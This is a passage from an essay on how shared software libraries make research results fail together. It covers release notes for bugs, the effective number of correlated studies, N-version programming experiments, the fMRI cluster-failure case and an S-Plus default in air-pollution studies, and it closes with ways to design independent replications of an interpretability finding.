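When library maintainers fix a bug, they know more about it than anyone else, but a release note that reads only "fix loss computation" records little of that knowledge. A useful note gives the first and last affected versions, the settings that trigger the bug, the direction and rough size of the error, and a few lines of code that reproduce it. Libraries should warn users only when they use the faulty combination of settings. The Mistral tokenizer warning also appeared for unrelated models, so it didn't help users tell whether the bug affected their own results.

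If a library keeps the old behaviour as an option, authors can reproduce an old number exactly, and researchers can measure the effect of the bug by switching the bug on and off while everything else stays the same. Mosbach's team did this with the bias correction across several learning rates and training lengths.

After a default changes, a learning rate tuned under the old behaviour may no longer suit the new one, as the new search in *Tulu 3* illustrates. Older published scores also stop being comparable with new ones. On the MetFaces dataset, StyleGAN2 has an FID (lower is better) of 57.46 with the faulty PyTorch resizing and 65.32 with the sound one. A new model that scored 60 with the sound function would be better than StyleGAN2 but would look worse beside the older published number. Authors therefore have to rescore their baselines, which is possible only if somebody kept the images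 or the weights.

Leaving the default alone usually does more harm than changing it, because every new study adds to the number of exposed results, while switching disrupts work only once. When Hugging Face fixed its loss calculation, it wrote that "when defaults become non-intuitive, they are bound to be changed". The change does least harm if it arrives in a numbered release, the old behaviour stays available under an explicit name, and every results file includes the version number. Maintainers have a stronger reason to wait when the fix itself is uncertain. Hugging Face left DROP off its leaderboard because it didn't want to use years of GPU time on a second scoring program that might also be wrong.

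## Weighing agreement between studies that share a library

Readers can look up whether a study used a library version with a known bug, but for bugs that nobody has found, they tend to rely on agreement between studies. Suppose 20 groups repeat our researcher's experiment and all find a direction that makes a model give in to false claims. It seems unlikely that they all made the same mistake, but if they all used Transformers and TransformerLens, they ran much of the same code, and one error in it could have misled them all.

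### What repeated studies are worth

Suppose $n$ studies estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\,r\big].$$

The average of $m$ unrelated studies has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of unrelated studies that would be just as informative:

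$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

With 20 studies and a correlation of 0.3, $m$ is $20/6.7$, or about 3. The standard error of the average is $0.58\sigma$, but a reader who assumes the studies are independent would calculate $0.22\sigma$. Running more such studies hardly helps, because $m$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 3.3 here. The twentieth study raises $m$ by less than 0.02, while a study with unrelated errors, properly weighted, would raise it by 1.

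The correlation $r$ is the share of the error variance that comes from causes the studies have in common. Readers can't estimate it from the published results, because a shared error moves every result by the same amount. The variance of the results around their average is only $\sigma^2(1-r)$, so for a given $\sigma^2$, the studies agree more closely as $r$ increases. Reviewers who judge reliability by how closely the results match would be most confident when $r$ is largest.

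A bug can also produce a false finding. Suppose each of five studies has a 5% chance of an artefact that produces the same false finding. If the artefacts are independent, the probability that all five studies are wrong is $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million. If there is also a 2% chance that the library they share contains a bug that produces the finding in any study that uses it, that probability rises to about 2%.

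| Number of studies | All wrong, separate artefacts only | All wrong, with a possible shared bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.00% |

The second study is well worth running, but after the third, more studies on the same code leave the risk at 2%. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured how often a library bug produces a false finding. The risk has a minimum whatever the numbers are, and only a study that doesn't depend on the bug can lower it.

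### More tools, less separate code

The amount of shared code is growing, partly by design. In *The Transformers Library* (2025), Hugging Face said it wanted the rest of the field's software to support any model that Transformers supports. Popular training packages, including Axolotl, Unsloth, DeepSpeed and TRL, already worked with the library, which was gaining about three model architectures a week. In Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable*, the maintainers write that the library has millions of users and that they want it to be "the source of truth for all model definitions".

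Inference engines used to be an exception because their programmers wrote their own versions of each model. Now vLLM users can set `model_impl="transformers"` to run the Transformers code with vLLM's faster attention and batching. vLLM added this option because adding a model to vLLM takes more work than adding it to Transformers, so users of new models had to wait (vLLM, 2025). SGLang has a similar option (Hugging Face, *Transformers backend integration in SGLang*), and Hugging Face's own engine, TGI, falls back on Transformers for models it doesn't implement. Speed used to be a reason to keep the hand-written versions, but Hugging Face now reports that the Transformers route is at least as fast as vLLM's own code on three Qwen3 models of very different sizes.

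Reusing the code this way, called wrapping, prevents porting errors. vLLM's Gemma 3 bug, in which every layer used the sliding attention window, couldn't have happened if vLLM had run the Transformers model with its original settings. TransformerLens made the same tradeoff when its new loader began running Hugging Face models directly.

Wrapping also removes a check, because comparing two frameworks is informative only if different people wrote the two versions. If Transformers had the wrong rotary base for a new model, an engine that wraps Transformers would give the same wrong logits, whereas a separately written engine would probably give different ones, and somebody might investigate.

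Wrapping is probably good on balance for an individual study, since hand-written ports often had faults. But the field as a whole would be safer if at least one engine kept its own version of each widely studied model and its developers regularly compared it with Transformers.

### Why separately written programs fail together

A second implementation is less independent than it looks, because separate teams can make the same mistakes. Engineers learned this from N-version programming, a method for safety-critical software in which several teams write the same program and the system takes the majority answer. The method's supporters had usually assumed that the teams' mistakes would be unrelated.

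Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this assumption fails. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input $x$. If a test picks inputs at random, a single version fails with an average probability of $E[\theta]$, and two versions written without any contact both fail with a probability of

$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

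The failures are independent only if the variance in difficulty is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. In reality some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who work separately tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with a made-up distribution of failures among versions of a program written by different programmers. On about 99% of inputs, no version fails, and on each of the rest, between 1% and 10% of versions fail. An average version therefore fails on 0.02% of inputs. But when one version fails, a second has a 3% chance of failing on the same input, about 145 times what it would be if failures were independent. A majority vote among five versions makes failures about 100 times rarer than with a single version, compared with more than 100,000 times rarer with independent failures.

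Adding versions to a vote makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong. For example, a vote among the early 2024 ports of Google's first Gemma models would have chosen the wrong form of the GELU function.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe shared errors, because the chance of a joint failure varies with the input. This is a fair objection to the formula with $r$. Two groups that use the same tokenizer but different training code might have almost perfectly correlated errors on Hindi text and unrelated errors in their gradients. Each correlation applies only to one claim and the code behind it, so readers should ask which shared component could have produced that claim.

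In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the experiment. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

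Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. The shared faults occurred at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several.

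Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and the experimenters answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but only for one small program, and left open whether the result holds for others.

The same counts support using a second implementation. When one version failed, another version picked at random failed on the same input only about 2% of the time. One poor program caused half of all the failures, but even without it the figure would be below 4%. Comparing two versions would therefore have exposed at least 96% of the failures, even though the failures weren't independent.

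Machine-learning libraries probably do worse than this, because their programmers read and copy each other's code. Six packages copied the omission of bias correction from Google's version of Adam. Programmers who write their own code can also make the same mistake. Pärnamaa's scan found many projects with the same random-number error, which arose because each author had combined the same two libraries in the same natural way.

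Language models have made additional versions much easier to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. A researcher could ask a coding model to write a new implementation of Llama from its technical report. But the model has probably seen the Transformers code in training and may repeat its choices, so agreement between the new version and Transformers would be weaker evidence than agreement with a version written by someone who had never read that code.

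### Three brain-imaging packages with one assumption

Neuroscience has a well-documented example of separate programs with the same error. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow at thousands of small points in the brain, called voxels. To find active regions, software first keeps the voxels that pass a threshold, such as $p = 0.01$, and then tests whether any cluster of neighbouring voxels is too large to be due to chance. The three dominant packages are SPM, FSL and AFNI.

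Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested all three packages on data with a known answer. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and ran 3 million group analyses as if the people had been doing tasks. Since nobody had done a task, any active region or difference between groups was false. The packages should have reported a false result in 5% of the analyses. Tests of single voxels stayed within that limit, but cluster tests exceeded it, reaching 70% in the worst case.

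All three packages assumed that the correlation between the noise at two points falls with their distance $d$ as a Gaussian curve, $e^{-d^2/2b^2}$. In real scans the correlation has a much longer tail. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, fitted it with

$$a\,e^{-d^2/2b^2} + (1-a)\,e^{-d/c}.$$

For example, with $a = 0.5$, $b = 4$ mm and $c = 10$ mm, points 12 mm apart have a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.01 under the Gaussian curve alone. Noise with long-range correlation forms large clusters more often than the software calculates, so researchers mistake chance clusters for brain activity.

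AFNI also had its own bug, which lasted 15 years. To set its cluster threshold, the program simulated noise and smoothed it, but the smoothing included zeros from outside the simulated volume, which made the threshold slightly too small. Press reports blamed this bug for invalidating years of research. Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, reran the simulations with and without the bug and found that it had added at most 1 to 2 percentage points of false positives at a voxel threshold of 0.001 and 3 to 5 at 0.01. At the looser threshold, where false positive rates were highest, the Gaussian assumption raised them much more than the bug did. Cox and colleagues have an interest in defending their software, but their rerun used public data, and the original study's scripts are also public.

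They also objected to the headline figure of 70%, which was the worst of more than 3,000 simulated cases and didn't come from AFNI. Most results were between 15% and 40% at the looser threshold and between 5% and 15% at the stricter one. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that cluster tests fail only when the threshold is loose, and that this was already well known. But many researchers kept using the loose threshold, so the argument defends the theory better than it defends the published studies.

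fMRI researchers' choice of threshold depended heavily on the package they used. The default is 0.001 in SPM and 0.01 in FSL, according to *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an earlier version of the work. Most users chose the default value. In a sample of 480 papers in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), 206 of the 298 that used SPM had a threshold of 0.001, and 44 of the 68 that used FSL had 0.01. Two groups that both used FSL could therefore find the same false region partly because they both used a threshold its developers had picked years earlier.

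The original paper stated that its results called some 40,000 studies into question, nearly the whole fMRI literature. Nichols regretted the number and published a rough estimate of about 3,500 papers on the blog. He calculated that of the 40,000 papers, about 80% contain original data, 59% of those correct for testing many voxels, 79% of those use cluster tests, and 24% of those use a threshold of 0.01 or looser. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later put the figure at a minimum of 10% of 23,000 studies. Nichols pointed out that strong effects in these papers probably survive and weak ones may be noise. The same distinction applies to results exposed to a library bug.

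The three packages had separate developers, but comparing their outputs would not have revealed the assumption they shared. Researchers found the error using data with a known answer and a permutation test. The permutation test shuffles the group labels many times to see how large clusters get by chance, so it doesn't need the Gaussian curve. It was accurate in most settings but gave too many false positives in some one-group analyses.

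### A default in air-pollution research

A default setting in a shared program caused a similar problem in epidemiology. Many studies of air pollution and daily deaths used a function in S-Plus, a commercial statistics program, that refines its estimate in rounds and stops when the changes become small. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that the default stopping rule was too loose for these studies because the effect of pollution is very small.

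Suppose, for example, that the correct value of a coefficient is 0.004, the first estimate is 0.010 and each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The first round changes the estimate by 0.0006. A program that stops when the change is below 0.001 would then report 0.0094, more than twice the correct value. The same rule would be accurate enough for a coefficient of 2 or 3.

The new analyses generally produced smaller estimates, but the link between particle pollution and deaths remained. Adding data from more cities could not have exposed the fault, because the same default applied to every city analysed with the function.

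### The case for common tools

Shared libraries also prevent many errors. A researcher who writes her own training code has to get the label shift, the loss mask and the token count right, and nobody else is likely to test her code. Even muellerzr, a Hugging Face engineer working on this part of the code, shifted the labels twice in a short demonstration of the loss fix. If private code has a 10% chance of a serious error and the shared library has a 2% chance, a single study is much safer using the library.

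Common tools also make results comparable. When two groups use the same version of the same harness, the scoring method can't explain a difference between their models' scores. In the MMLU episode, by contrast, three programs gave the same model very different scores. Repairs to common tools also reach more people. For example, one change to Transformers corrected the loss for every later user of the models it covered.

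These benefits are clearest for a single study. With the same invented percentages, two studies on unrelated private code would both have a serious error only 1% of the time, while any number of studies on the shared library would all have one 2% of the time. Real private code is less independent than that, as the random-number error shows. Still, it seems sensible for most studies to use the shared library and for a few important findings to be tested again on different code.

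### Whether many users are enough

The loss error persisted for about three years after it was first reported, even though thousands of people were running the faulty code. More users wouldn't obviously have helped, because the loss curves they saw looked plausible. This is hard to reconcile with the argument, often made by supporters of common tools, that a library with enough users doesn't need a second test because somebody will notice any serious bug.

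Daniel Han found the errors in the first Gemma models within about two weeks because he could compare Google's results and several implementations. People had no such reference for the loss error until they began comparing accumulated batches with full batches.

Flaws have gone unnoticed for longer in other fields. According to Stanford's reproducibility centre, brain imaging researchers took more than twenty years to discover the flaw in their most common methods, and they could do so only because large collections of scans had become public.

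Having many users is good protection against crashes and garbled text, because anyone can recognize them. Finding a silent bug depends on how many people run a comparison that could fail. If none of a library's million users runs one, a silent bug can last for years, even though one careful person with a reference could find it in a week or two.

### What a second study should change

A second study checks the first only to the extent that it changes something that could have caused an error in the first. Our researcher found that subtracting a direction from the residual stream makes a model stop agreeing with false claims. The table lists ways another group could repeat her work.

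| What the second study changes | What both studies could still get wrong |
|---|---|
| Prompts and random seeds | Any error in the code or the default settings |
| The model, with the same libraries | Errors in shared steps, such as the loss, the hooks or the scoring |
| The engine, with vLLM running Transformers code | The model code, the tokenizer and the template |
| The model code, written separately | Misreadings of the same paper or code, and the tokenizer if both use it |
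| The method for testing the claim | Assumptions behind the question itself |

Most replications change the prompts or the model. This helps show that a finding isn't specific to one dataset, but it leaves the library as a possible cause. A group that does change the inference engine should record whether the engine ran its own implementation of the model or the one from Transformers.

Changing the method usually gives the strongest check. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to versions that teams develop in deliberately different ways, and finds that this makes joint failures less likely. If $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ are the failure rates under two methods, both fail with a probability of

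$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

With a single method, the last term is a variance and can't be negative. With two methods, it can be close to zero, or negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. For our researcher's claim, a second group could fine-tune the model on examples of polite disagreement, without changing the activations directly, and then test whether the activation along her direction shrinks. An error in where she attached her hook, for example, would then be unlikely to produce the same answer.

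A group that lacks the resources to write new code can still copy the design of the brain-imaging study and use data with a known answer. It could randomly relabel which prompts contain a false claim, compute a steering vector from the random groups and repeat the whole analysis 100 times. If these vectors reduce agreement about as often as the real one does, the procedure produces the effect without any special direction. Because relabelling alone would not reveal a fault that hides real effects, the group should also test a case where the effect is certainly present, such as a small model fine-tuned to agree only when a prompt contains a particular word.

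Readers can apply the same idea to existing studies by grouping them according to the code behind the claim. If 20 studies all use one library and their errors correlate at 0.3, they count as about 3 independent studies. If 10 of them instead use a second library with unrelated errors, each group counts as 2.7, for a total of 5.4. Readers can group studies this way only if each paper names the library that ran each step, including libraries that another tool loaded in the background.
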